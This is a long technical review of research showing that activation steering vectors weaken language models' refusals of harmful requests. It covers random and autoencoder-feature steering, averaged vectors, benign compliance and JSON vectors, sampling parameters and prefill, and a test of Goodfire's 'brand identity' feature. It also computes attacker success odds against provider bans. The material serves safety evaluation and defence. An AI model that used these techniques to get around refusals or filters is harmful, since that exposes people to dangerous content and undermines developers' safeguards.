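Those three benchmarks don't measure harmful compliance, but Korznikov and colleagues did, using the 100 requests from JailbreakBench that every model refused without steering. They added a vector at one layer to the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. Some vectors were random directions, which have no intended meaning and so show how easily any disturbance can stop a model from refusing. Others were features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

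The first experiment used a single request for instructions on making a weapon and applied 1,000 random vectors to each of three models at a range of strengths. For Falcon 3 7B, the harmful compliance rate peaked at 3% at a moderate strength. It then declined because the replies became nonsensical, which the judge counts as safe, and not because the model started refusing again.

Llama 3.1 8B needed stronger steering but reached a much higher rate, 18% at c = 2. That was the strongest setting tested, so the experiment doesn't show where Llama's rate peaks. It must fall eventually, since the prompt stops mattering at extreme strengths. The 1–13% range for random steering in the paper's abstract leaves out this result.

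Adding random vectors stopped Llama from refusing most often when they were applied in the middle layers, and much less often in the late ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that refusals form in the early and middle layers, where a disturbance can prevent them. The difference may also be partly because a vector added late has fewer remaining layers through which to affect the output.

Developers steer with autoencoder features because people can read their meaning, but these features were no safer than random directions. With the same request, layer and strength, their harmful compliance rates were one to four percentage points higher.

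In the main experiment, the researchers tested all 100 requests with 1,000 random directions each, producing 100,000 replies per model. For each model, they chose a strength that barely lowered its MMLU score, with a loss of under 1% for Llama. On average, Llama gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The rate varied widely by subject. Llama's was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% each for sexual content and economic harm.

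Autoencoder features also averaged 4.6% on Llama, although a caption in the paper gives a range of 4.5–5.6% for the two kinds of vector. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers added the features at a somewhat later layer than the random directions. At this strength, the features unlocked the weapon request only 1% of the time, so it was harder to unlock than most. A developer who tested only that request would have underestimated the risk.

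### Why a drop in quality gives no warning

The Llama result shows that steering can break refusals without making the model useless. At a strength that lowered its MMLU score by less than 1%, the model answered about one harmful request in 22. Limiting the strength to the range where the model still performs well would not have excluded this setting, and monitoring for incoherent text would not have detected the problem.

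An attacker wants to steer within the range where the model stays capable, because a harmful answer is useful only if it is coherent and correct. MMLU is a narrow test, so the steered models may have lost abilities it doesn't measure. But the judge counted a reply as harmful only if it made sense and supplied harmful content.

A low harmful compliance rate can also come from gibberish, so experimenters need to report coherence alongside it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5 27B, using 313 harmful requests at five steering strengths. Harmful compliance was low under weak steering and again under strong steering, but only the weak-steering result is evidence of safety, because under strong steering the output had degenerated into repeated symbols or nearly empty replies.

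### Can a developer screen out the dangerous vectors?

Of the 1,000 autoencoder features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 817 got at least one harmful answer out of Llama. This sounds as if nearly every feature were dangerous, but the average rate would lead us to expect an even higher number. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of success on each of 100 requests, the share with at least one success would be

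1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

or about 990 features. The 183 features that never succeeded suggest that some features really are safer than others, at least at this layer and strength. At the other extreme, the most dangerous feature unlocked 35 of the 100 requests, and it stood for a piece of ordinary grammar.

The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that unlocked at least five requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The lower number seems more plausible because 387 of the random directions reached five on the same model with the same average rate, but the published results don't show which is correct.

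Korznikov and colleagues found that features that had unlocked a request in one category rarely unlocked a random request in another. The rates were often close to the average for all features. Features that unlocked hard categories were slightly more likely to unlock easy ones, but the researchers found no other pattern. This makes dangerous features harder to detect, because a short test could find a feature that unlocks many kinds of request but may miss one that unlocks only a few.

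Short tests therefore miss a lot. If a feature unlocks five of the 100 requests and a developer screens it with ten chosen at random, there is about a 58% chance that the ten include none of those five. Even the full set has this weakness, since people can ask for far more than 100 harmful things.

Steering vectors that each work on only a few requests can be much more effective when combined, so an attacker may not need to find a new vector for every request. The researchers averaged a small set of random vectors that had each succeeded on the same single request, then tested the result on the other 99. Across the models, the averaged vectors produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random vectors. Falcon 3 7B went from 5.7% to 63.4%. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was also vulnerable, reaching 50.4%, about twice its rate with random vectors. On Qwen2.5 32B, the averaged vector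 was less effective than random ones.

A likely explanation is that the successful vectors share a weak component that undermines refusals, while the rest of each vector points somewhere different. Averaging preserves the shared part and mostly cancels the rest. The shared part may or may not be the refusal direction. For these tests, the researchers chose the strength that produced the most harmful answers on the one request, without limiting how much capability the model could lose. The rates are therefore a better guide to a deliberate attack than to ordinary use, and we can't compare them directly with the 4.6% average.

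### One vector, four behaviors

Many people who use steering vectors assume that applying one more strongly gives more of the same behavior. This assumption is part of the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah explained that, under this hypothesis, scaling a direction up should make its concept more intense, and adding two directions should combine their concepts. For example, adding the directions for "feedback" and "informal writing" would give informal feedback.

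Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a counterexample to each claim. For the first, he trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered the model toward a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, without producing the other three behaviors. For the second, he trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a separate task, but whose sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

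Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave strangely, using gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step toward a goal. One could object that a vector made by subtracting averages, or taken from an autoencoder, might be more natural and behave more predictably. Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. He argues that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who believes naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes his examples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

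The reply doesn't establish how often ordinary vectors behave this way. The experiments show that a network can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may still be linear. A developer who makes a sycophancy vector by the usual method has little reason to expect four separate behaviors from it. The objection is much weaker if someone else supplies the vector, because an attacker can also use gradient descent to make one with several behaviors. A vector that passes a safety test at its advertised strength could have been trained to do something else at a different strength.

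Ordinary vectors also show milder versions of the same problem. In the three-token example, the most likely token changes from A to B to C as α rises, even though the vector is fixed and the model is the simplest the theory allows. Falcon's harmful compliance rose and fell even though no one had optimized the vectors to produce that pattern.

### Why one strength is not enough to test

A safety test at one strength measures harm only at that strength. Harm doesn't always increase with α and can peak in the middle of the range, as it did with Falcon, so a test at the highest allowed strength can miss greater harm below it. If the model has broken down at the tested strength, the test would find almost no harm at all. Testing only the recommended strength can also miss problems, because a user who turns the vector down may reach a side effect that fades at higher strengths.

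A developer has to test a series of strengths, including those between the default and the maximum, and record harmful compliance and coherence at each. These tests will still miss a behavior that appears only between two tested strengths. An untested strength counts as out of range even if the developer has tested a weaker and a stronger one.

Testing 1,000 features on 100 requests at eight strengths and three depths takes 2.4 million replies for one model. If users can switch on two features at once, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and Hewitt's second experiment shows that two vectors that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A developer who can't test every setting can offer fewer, for example by allowing only a short list of vectors, each at a few fixed strengths and never in combination.

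## Why do steering vectors made for harmless purposes weaken refusals?

A company might add a steering vector to make its chatbot reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The vector is made from harmless examples and works as intended, but the model also starts answering harmful requests more often. Researchers have offered three explanations. Such vectors may partly cancel the refusal direction. They may change the first words of the reply and move the model's representation of a harmful request toward that of a harmless one. Or refusals may depend on a fragile computation that almost any disturbance can disrupt. Which explanation is right matters for defense, because a developer can subtract a known overlap with the refusal direction from a vector before using it, but has nothing specific to subtract if almost any disturbance weakens refusals.

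### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) find the refusal direction with the method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compute one candidate per layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. A candidate qualifies only if adding it causes refusals of harmless requests, removing it barely changes the replies to harmless requests, and it does not come from the last fifth of the layers. Of the candidates that qualify, they keep the one whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful requests. The search finds one direction that works well, but there may be others.

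Li and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They applied the vectors at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 to six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then with one of two simple attacks. The attacks tell the model either to open with an agreeable sentence or to avoid the phrases that refusals usually contain.

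In the leading example, Qwen2.5 14B answered 4% of the harmful requests without steering, 42% when steered toward self-awareness, and 80% when a simple attack was added to the steering. The 42% is hard to reconcile with the other reported results. Steering without an attack typically changed the rate by less than 15 points, and for this model the average change across all behaviors and strengths was only 3.3 points. With the agreeable-opening attack, the average change was 20.6 points, so the finding that steering makes simple attacks more effective is better supported.

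A behavior's name was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy and openness generally raised harmful compliance, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered it, and so did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect. The better predictor was the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted the line

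change in harmful compliance per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r)

where r is the refusal direction. With the agreeable-opening attack, the cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors on five of the models. On Qwen 14B, γ₁ was −181, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised harmful compliance by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular one. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship under this attack, though it did under the other attack and with no attack at all.

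Each line is based on only nine vectors. The lines were steeper for larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues interpret to mean that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But they did not scale the vectors to the length of each model's activations, so a strength of 1 may be a larger relative change in some models than in others.

### What does removing the overlap achieve?

A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the harm. To test that, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering. With r scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

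v′ = v − (v · r) r

where v · r multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, −4). Then v · r = 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, so the vector opposes refusal, with a cosine of about −0.45. The correction gives

v′ = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

and v′ · r = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. If a harmful request produces the activation (5, 0), its component along r is 3. Adding v lowers that component to 1, while adding v′ leaves it at 3.

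Averaged over behaviors, strengths and types of attack, the correction shrank the change in harmful compliance by only 11% on Qwen 3B and 15% to 25% on the other models. On Qwen 14B with the agreeable-opening attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This is good evidence that the overlap causes some of the harm, but most of the harm has another source.

The cosine predicts the effect well, yet removing the overlap achieves little. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal depends on several directions. In the example, suppose that the direction s = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r, also supports refusal. The original and corrected vectors both have a component of −4 along s, because subtracting a multiple of r doesn't change that component. If vectors that oppose r usually oppose s as well, the cosine with r will predict harm that comes mostly through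 s. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may recreate the component that the correction removed.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) repeated the correction with a wider range of attacks. The table gives average rates of harmful compliance.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
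| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors undid 45% of the increase on Qwen 14B, but about 13% on Qwen 7B and 15% on Llama. Removing a direction found by optimization restored most or all of the lost safety, so the harm seems to come from a removable part of these vectors that lies mostly outside the standard refusal direction.

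### Vectors for compliance and JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and an attacker who can only send it messages. They tested two steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

The compliance vector is meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. It is built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. The vector is the main direction separating the two in the model's activations, and steering pushes the model toward the helpful side. This is in effect a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so it isn't surprising that it also weakens refusals of harmful requests, even though it comes only from harmless ones.

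The JSON vector is a fairer test because formatting has no obvious connection to safety. It is the average difference between activations for requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. The program also adjusts the strength at each token so that the activation's component along the vector equals the average for requests that ask for JSON, which keeps the steered activation typical in that direction.

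On Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%. Xiong and colleagues also tested the vectors on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public collection. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of compliance with these requests from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

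They then added automated attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request based on the model's answers. The strongest attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Steering also raised the success rates of two weaker attacks, but that test used only 50 requests, so the smallest gain, from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector, was two more successes.

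The size of the JSON effect is uncertain. On a second set of harmful requests, the JSON vector reduced Gemma's refusals by 15 points according to one automatic judge and by only 5 according to another. Their ratings differed even more for Llama 3 without steering, giving refusal rates of 25% and 86%. Under both judges, the JSON vector lowered refusals on every model, but on Llama 3 the drop was only two or three points. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and softens the claim that benign steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to "can erode".

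### The first words of the reply

Xiong and colleagues trace the harm to the start of the reply. A refusal usually begins with words such as "Sorry, I can't", and because each token depends on the ones before it, a reply that opens agreeably tends to carry on that way. Roughly,

P(harmful reply) = P(agreeable opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose 80% of agreeable openings lead to a harmful answer. If steering raises the chance of such an opening from 2.5% to 48%, the harmful compliance rate rises from 2% to about 38%, even if steering changes nothing after the opening. The rise for Llama 3 was similar.

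To look for this pattern, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured how much steering changed the predicted probabilities at each token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. With both vectors, the change was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then settled quickly.

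The measurement fits their account, but it would fit almost any other, because refusals begin with the first words of a reply and anything that prevents them has to change those words. The analysis shows where in the reply steering takes effect, but not why.

### Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones

Their second analysis looks for the cause in the activations. A simple classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at every layer by computing a weighted sum, w · h, and comparing it with a threshold. Steering changes this score to

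w · h + α (w · v)

If w · v is negative, every harmful request moves toward the harmless side, and some cross the threshold.

This explanation is close to the overlap explanation in other terms. The refusal direction also comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so weights that separate the two groups will often point in a similar direction. Measuring the cosine between the JSON vector and the refusal direction would show how much the two explanations differ.

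To show the shift, Xiong and colleagues compressed Llama 3's activations at a late layer into a two-dimensional map and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. They call the map illustrative because the compression distorts distances. Their refusal figures are another reason for caution. By one judge's ratings, the compliance vector lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, but the JSON vector lowered it only to 83%. Those rates come from a different set of requests, but if crossing the line led to compliance, the two vectors should have had similar effects.

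Another vector came from mixed examples, which paired harmless requests with helpful openings and harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, Llama 3 answered 5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 36% under the plain compliance vector in the same test and 4% without steering. Refusals of harmless requests only fell from 2% to 1%, so the mixed vector may be safer mainly because it changes the model's behavior less, rather than because it reduces unwanted refusals while keeping the others.

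### Disturbance of the refusal computation

Korznikov and colleagues argue that steering disrupts refusals as they form in the early and middle layers. They reject the overlap explanation for the vectors they studied because the cosine similarities between harmful autoencoder features and a known refusal direction were close to zero.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) gives some evidence that refusals form gradually. On harmful prompts, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction grows from layer to layer, up to the layer where the researchers measured the direction. A vector added early could interrupt that growth without pointing against the refusal direction. The researchers also found that removing certain features in an early layer activated backup features in later layers that also contribute to refusal, so some disturbances should not weaken refusals.

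The weak transfer between requests is stronger evidence against a single refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component along r exceeds a threshold that differs between requests. A vector that lowers the component enough to make the model comply with one request should then also make it comply with every request that has a higher threshold. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency toward this pattern.

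A control experiment in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers compared a random feature with one intended to make models refuse harmful requests more often. The random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, which they interpreted as indiscriminate disruption. However, a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse either, so this is weaker evidence than a rise in harmful answers would be.

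### Steering against over-refusal

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for reducing this over-refusal. In the main comparison, each method also included a safeguard meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The researchers scored safety on harmful requests, first alone and then with known jailbreak prompts in front of them. The table shows the scores without steering, out of 100, and the range of changes across the five methods.

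| Model | Ordinary requests | Change | With jailbreaks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

With most methods, models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before, but every method made jailbreaks more effective on every model. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would usually have approved the vector.

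Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen2.5 7B. The model's activations for harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests when the harmful requests included a jailbreak prompt. Suppose the model refuses when the score w · h is above 0. A plain harmful request might score 5, and one with a jailbreak prompt might score 1. A vector that lowers every score by 2 leaves the plain request at 3, so the model still refuses it, but takes the other to −1, so the model no longer refuses it. This would also explain why Li and colleagues saw much larger effects with attacks than without them.

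One of the five methods is directly relevant to the overlap explanation. It starts with the direction that separates falsely refused requests from ordinary harmless ones. It then uses the projection from the worked example to remove all of that direction's overlap with the standard refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering with the resulting vector still reduced safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

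### Vectors made from bad training data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a steering vector can do the same. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, and added the average difference to the original model's activations.

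The original Qwen3.5 27B gave coherent harmful answers to none of 313 harmful requests. The fine-tuned version did so for 19.8% and the steered original for 23.3%. Across six models, the steered rate ranged from 11% to 58%. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also raised the rate. These vectors weren't made for a harmless purpose, but none came from examples of a model answering the kinds of request in the test. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, whereas the original work on emergent misalignment mainly examined bad answers to innocent questions. The results are therefore better evidence of lost refusals than of broadly bad behavior.

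A vector from secure code, applied in the same way, produced no harmful answers, and nearly every reply was coherent. This suggests that a vector's direction affects whether it weakens refusals. But the researchers did not give the two vectors the same length, so the secure-code vector may have disturbed the model less.

The researchers steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of each reply, yet the harmful answers continued after the steering stopped, as Xiong and colleagues' account of the opening words would predict. They also tried compressing the insecure-code vectors to fewer dimensions while keeping their length. The harmful answers disappeared with one dimension and reached a rate of 13% with ten, and further dimensions did not raise the rate, so the effect evidently depends on several directions at once.

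### Can overlap and disturbance both be right?

Li and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues steered at broadly similar depths, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Their vectors differ more. Li and colleagues used vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy and survival instinct. Safety training plausibly shapes how a model answers questions about these behaviors, so there is some reason to expect their vectors to overlap with refusal. There is much less reason to expect this of a feature for brand identity, one of the most harmful that Korznikov and colleagues found.

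The model may matter too. Korznikov and colleagues tested their features on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Kasneci found that removing the refusal direction from behavior vectors on the same model undid only about 15% of the harm. The standard refusal direction seems to explain little of the harm on this model, whatever the source of the vector.

A steering vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is near zero can still weaken the refusal component, because the shift also depends on the vector's length. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any fixed direction. A random vector as long as the activation would therefore raise or lower the refusal component by about 1.6% of the activation's length. A behavior vector a tenth as long, with a cosine of −0.16, would lower it by the same amount.

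The two studies also measured effects in ways that favor their own conclusions. Li and colleagues calculated the change per unit of strength as

(rate at +1.5 − rate at −1.5) / 3

Their regression cannot detect a general disturbance, because a vector that raised harmful compliance from 4% to 14% in both directions would score zero. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, used only requests that the unsteered models always refused. Vectors that strengthened refusal therefore could not lower the compliance rate, and only vectors that weakened refusal could show an effect.

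Applying each vector with both signs would help separate the explanations. If a vector weakens refusals by overlap, reversing it should strengthen them, whereas a general disturbance should weaken them with either sign. Li and colleagues observed a rough reversal for behavior vectors, which favors overlap, though the overlap may involve more than the standard refusal direction. Testing random vectors and autoencoder features this way would require requests that the model already answers some of the time without steering, so that the answer rate could fall as well as rise.

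## Who can change the settings, and what does an attacker gain?

Anyone who can message a chatbot can try to jailbreak it with a prompt, so access to a setting helps an attacker only if it offers something more, such as a higher success rate, less work, or a way into other people's conversations. How much it helps depends on what the attacker can change and how much of the results they can see.

| Position | Can change | Can observe | What the setting adds to a jailbreak prompt |
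|---|---|---|---|
| End user with presets | A choice among options the developer has fixed | Replies | Usually little, unless a preset weakens refusals |
| Business customer | The system prompt, the tools and some numeric options | Replies, and why a filter blocked a request | Priority over user messages, and control of other people's conversations |
| Customer of a steering interface | Which features to steer, and how strongly | Replies, and sometimes activations and token scores | A way past refusals that needs no clever wording |
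| Supplier of vectors or adapters | What other people install | Usually nothing | Hidden behavior in products that innocent people run |
| Owner of open weights | Everything | Everything | Loss of refusals on nearly all requests, with no provider watching |

One person can hold several of these positions. For example, a business customer who rents a hosted model can also download an open one, look for dangerous settings in it, and then try them on the hosted model.

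### Users who only choose presets and write prompts

A preset is a setting that the developer wrote in advance, such as a "concise" or "playful" style. Users can pick one but can't edit it, so the developer could have tested every setting available to users. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), from Goodfire, which was then selling access to steerable models, proposes sliders that let users adjust how an assistant communicates. Sliders are harder to test exhaustively because their positions can be combined. Six sliders with five positions each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 settings.

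An attacker can also benefit from a setting they don't control. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the developer's vectors for compliance and JSON output made existing jailbreak methods more successful, although the attacker could neither change the vectors nor observe the model's activations.

The attacker doesn't need to know that the developer has steered the model. Only the developer can fix the problem, by running jailbreak attempts against each preset before offering it.

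### Business customers

A business customer who uses the model through an API writes the system prompt. The instruction hierarchy ranks that prompt above anything a user types, so the model should be more likely to follow a hostile instruction in the system prompt than one in a user's message.

A hostile system prompt affects everyone who uses the product, while a jailbreak prompt changes only the conversation in which someone enters it. For example, the victims of the app selling sham medical products in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 would have been customers asking ordinary questions.

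A provider can review a business customer's system prompt before it is used, as CoSAlign requires for safety configs, and can close the customer's account. Closing accounts is harder when the customer is a platform that resells access to many customers of its own. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a platform has been able since October to tell Anthropic which of its customers each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban only that customer.

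When a safety classifier on Claude Opus 5.5 declines a request, the response includes the policy area involved, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. An honest developer can use this to send the request to a more suitable model, but an attacker can use it to work out which filter to get around.

### Sampling parameters

Many APIs have let customers change how the program draws each token from the model's probabilities. The best-known option is *temperature*, T, which changes the probability of token z to

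p_T(z) ∝ p(z)^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Before a token is sampled, *top-k* discards all but the k most likely tokens, while *top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request has a 95% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 5% chance of beginning with an agreeable opening. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of the agreeable opening to about 19%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the chance to about 0.3%. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 means the reply always begins with a refusal, because the refusal's 95% probability already exceeds the 90% threshold. A high temperature also makes every later token more random, so the answer the attacker gets is less reliable.

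In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that changing the generation settings was enough to make open-weight models of the time answer harmful requests. A developer who tested those models only at one default configuration would have missed the problem.

### What providers allow in late 2026

The large providers have since withdrawn most of these options from their newer models. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Haiku 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. It tightened its restrictions in 2026, and says that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, and that Haiku 5.5 may do so too. LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many companies' models, documents the same restriction on temperature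 and top-p for Claude Fable 5.1.

Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese guide to configuring models, lists temperature, top-k, top-p and two penalties that discourage repetition as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models. OpenAI rejects the temperature option on GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one control, reasoning effort, which has five levels from "low" to "max".

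Older models still accept some of these values. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, allows non-default sampling settings, but Anthropic warns that the resulting text may not carry the watermark that identifies it as Claude's.

Some services ignore the withdrawn options instead of returning an error. Schmalbach (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes this behavior in two of Google's Gemini models. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, quotes Google as saying that future generations will return an error. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, drops the values from requests to Sonnet 5 without failing them, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An attacker gains nothing from a number that the service ignores. But a developer who sets the temperature to 0 and runs safety tests may believe they have tested the model's most likely reply when they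 have tested randomly sampled replies.

The withdrawal of *prefill* probably matters more for safety. Prefill let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. When the released Claude Opus 4 complied with a harmful system prompt, someone had usually used prefill. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reject prefill, and Haiku 5.5 can reject it too.

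Business customers can still write their own system prompts, and recent Claude models also accept new system messages partway through a conversation. A customer can therefore combine instructions that nobody has tested together. Customers can also still adjust reasoning effort, within limits. On Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic no longer lets them turn reasoning off or force the model to call a tool.

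Some settings control filters outside the model. AI SDK, another library for calling models, lists thresholds at which Gemini's safety filter blocks content in categories such as harassment. One threshold blocks nothing. Choosing it removes a layer of protection but leaves the model's own refusals in place, so the effect of this setting needs a separate test.

### The "brand identity" test

The options above let customers choose words, tokens and effort levels, while Goodfire's Ember service let them change activations. According to Goodfire, Ember offered two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Customers steered these models with features from a sparse autoencoder.

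Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows that customers could search for features by meaning, or describe a behavior and let the service choose the features and their strengths. They could make a feature switch on only under certain conditions. They could also see which features were active at each token and the scores of possible next tokens. Few users of a hosted chatbot can see this kind of information, which would help an attacker learn why an attempt had failed.

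Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It also said it monitored and filtered what users sent and what the models returned.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the service with a feature labeled "brand identity", which sounds useful for keeping a company's writing style consistent. They chose it because it was one of the most harmful features in their own experiments. With the service's default steering options, Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests.

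The published examples cover five requests. In some, the model gave a disclaimer and then complied anyway, for instance saying that it wouldn't write a scam email and then writing one. In others, it presented the harmful content as fiction. Screening features by their labels could not have caught this feature, and the replies evidently got past any filter on the output.

Korznikov and colleagues give no success rate for the service, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it worked. Most of the published replies would also have been only modestly useful to a criminal. They include generic scam and blackmail messages that many people could write themselves.

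The interface added little to what an expert attacker could already do, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and steer it on their own hardware. The interface mainly removed the need for hardware and technical skill. The same interface on a closed model would add far more, because outsiders otherwise have no way to change its activations.

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its website saying that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. But Goodfire had released the autoencoder itself, so someone running Llama 3.1 8B on their own computer can still use the feature.

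### What repeated tries achieve

In their larger experiment on Llama, Korznikov and colleagues found an average harmful compliance rate of 4.6%. That sounds low, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each try had a 4.6% chance of success and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. The same arithmetic explains why a small loss of caution can matter when the attacker uses automated jailbreaks. If steering raised the chance per try from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would rise from 33% to 56%.

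Real attempts are not independent, partly because of how the model chooses its words. Korznikov and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so repeating a request with the same vector would give the same reply. For a chance at a different reply, an attacker has to change something, such as the vector or the wording, or use random sampling.

Requests also differ in difficulty, and an attacker who wants one particular answer faces the same difficulty on every try. With random vectors, Llama's average rate was 13% for fraud and deception and 0.1% for economic harm. At those rates, the chances of at least one success in twenty tries are 94% and 2%, which average 48%. Applying the formula to the average of the two rates, 6.55%, gives 74%. This overstates the attacker's chances because extra tries add little when a request is either easy or nearly hopeless. Each category rate is an average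 over several requests, so the true variation is wider. The 61% figure is therefore probably too high for a request chosen at random from the whole collection.

An attacker who learns from each result can do better than the formula suggests. The most dangerous feature unlocked 35 of the 100 requests, so a single try with it was worth about nine tries at the average rate. It might do somewhat worse on new requests, since it was the best of 1,000 features on these ones. But once an attacker finds such a feature, they can reuse or share it, so the average rate soon understates their chances.

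Averages can also make an unsafe category look safe. The economic harm rate of 0.1% comes from 1,000 random vectors. If the category contained a tenth of the requests, about ten of its 10,000 replies were harmful. Whether those ten matter depends on what they contain and whether an attacker can find the vectors that produced them.

Searching is risky on a hosted service because the provider can see the failures. Suppose the provider bans an attacker after each failed try with probability 10%. With a 4.6% chance of success per try, the attacker succeeds before being banned with probability

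0.046 / (0.046 + 0.954 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If there were no bans and each try were independent, an attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. An attacker who arrives with a setting that works 35% of the time has an 84% chance of succeeding before being banned, so bans are much more effective against people who search for a working setting on the service than against people who have already searched elsewhere. To know how much protection its bans give, a provider has to estimate the success rate of the worst setting an attacker could bring.

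### Suppliers of vectors and adapters

A supplier makes vectors, adapters or modified models for other people to install. Suppliers usually can't see their users' conversations, but they can affect users who have no intention of attacking anything. A jailbreak prompt can affect those users only if an attacker gets it into their conversations.

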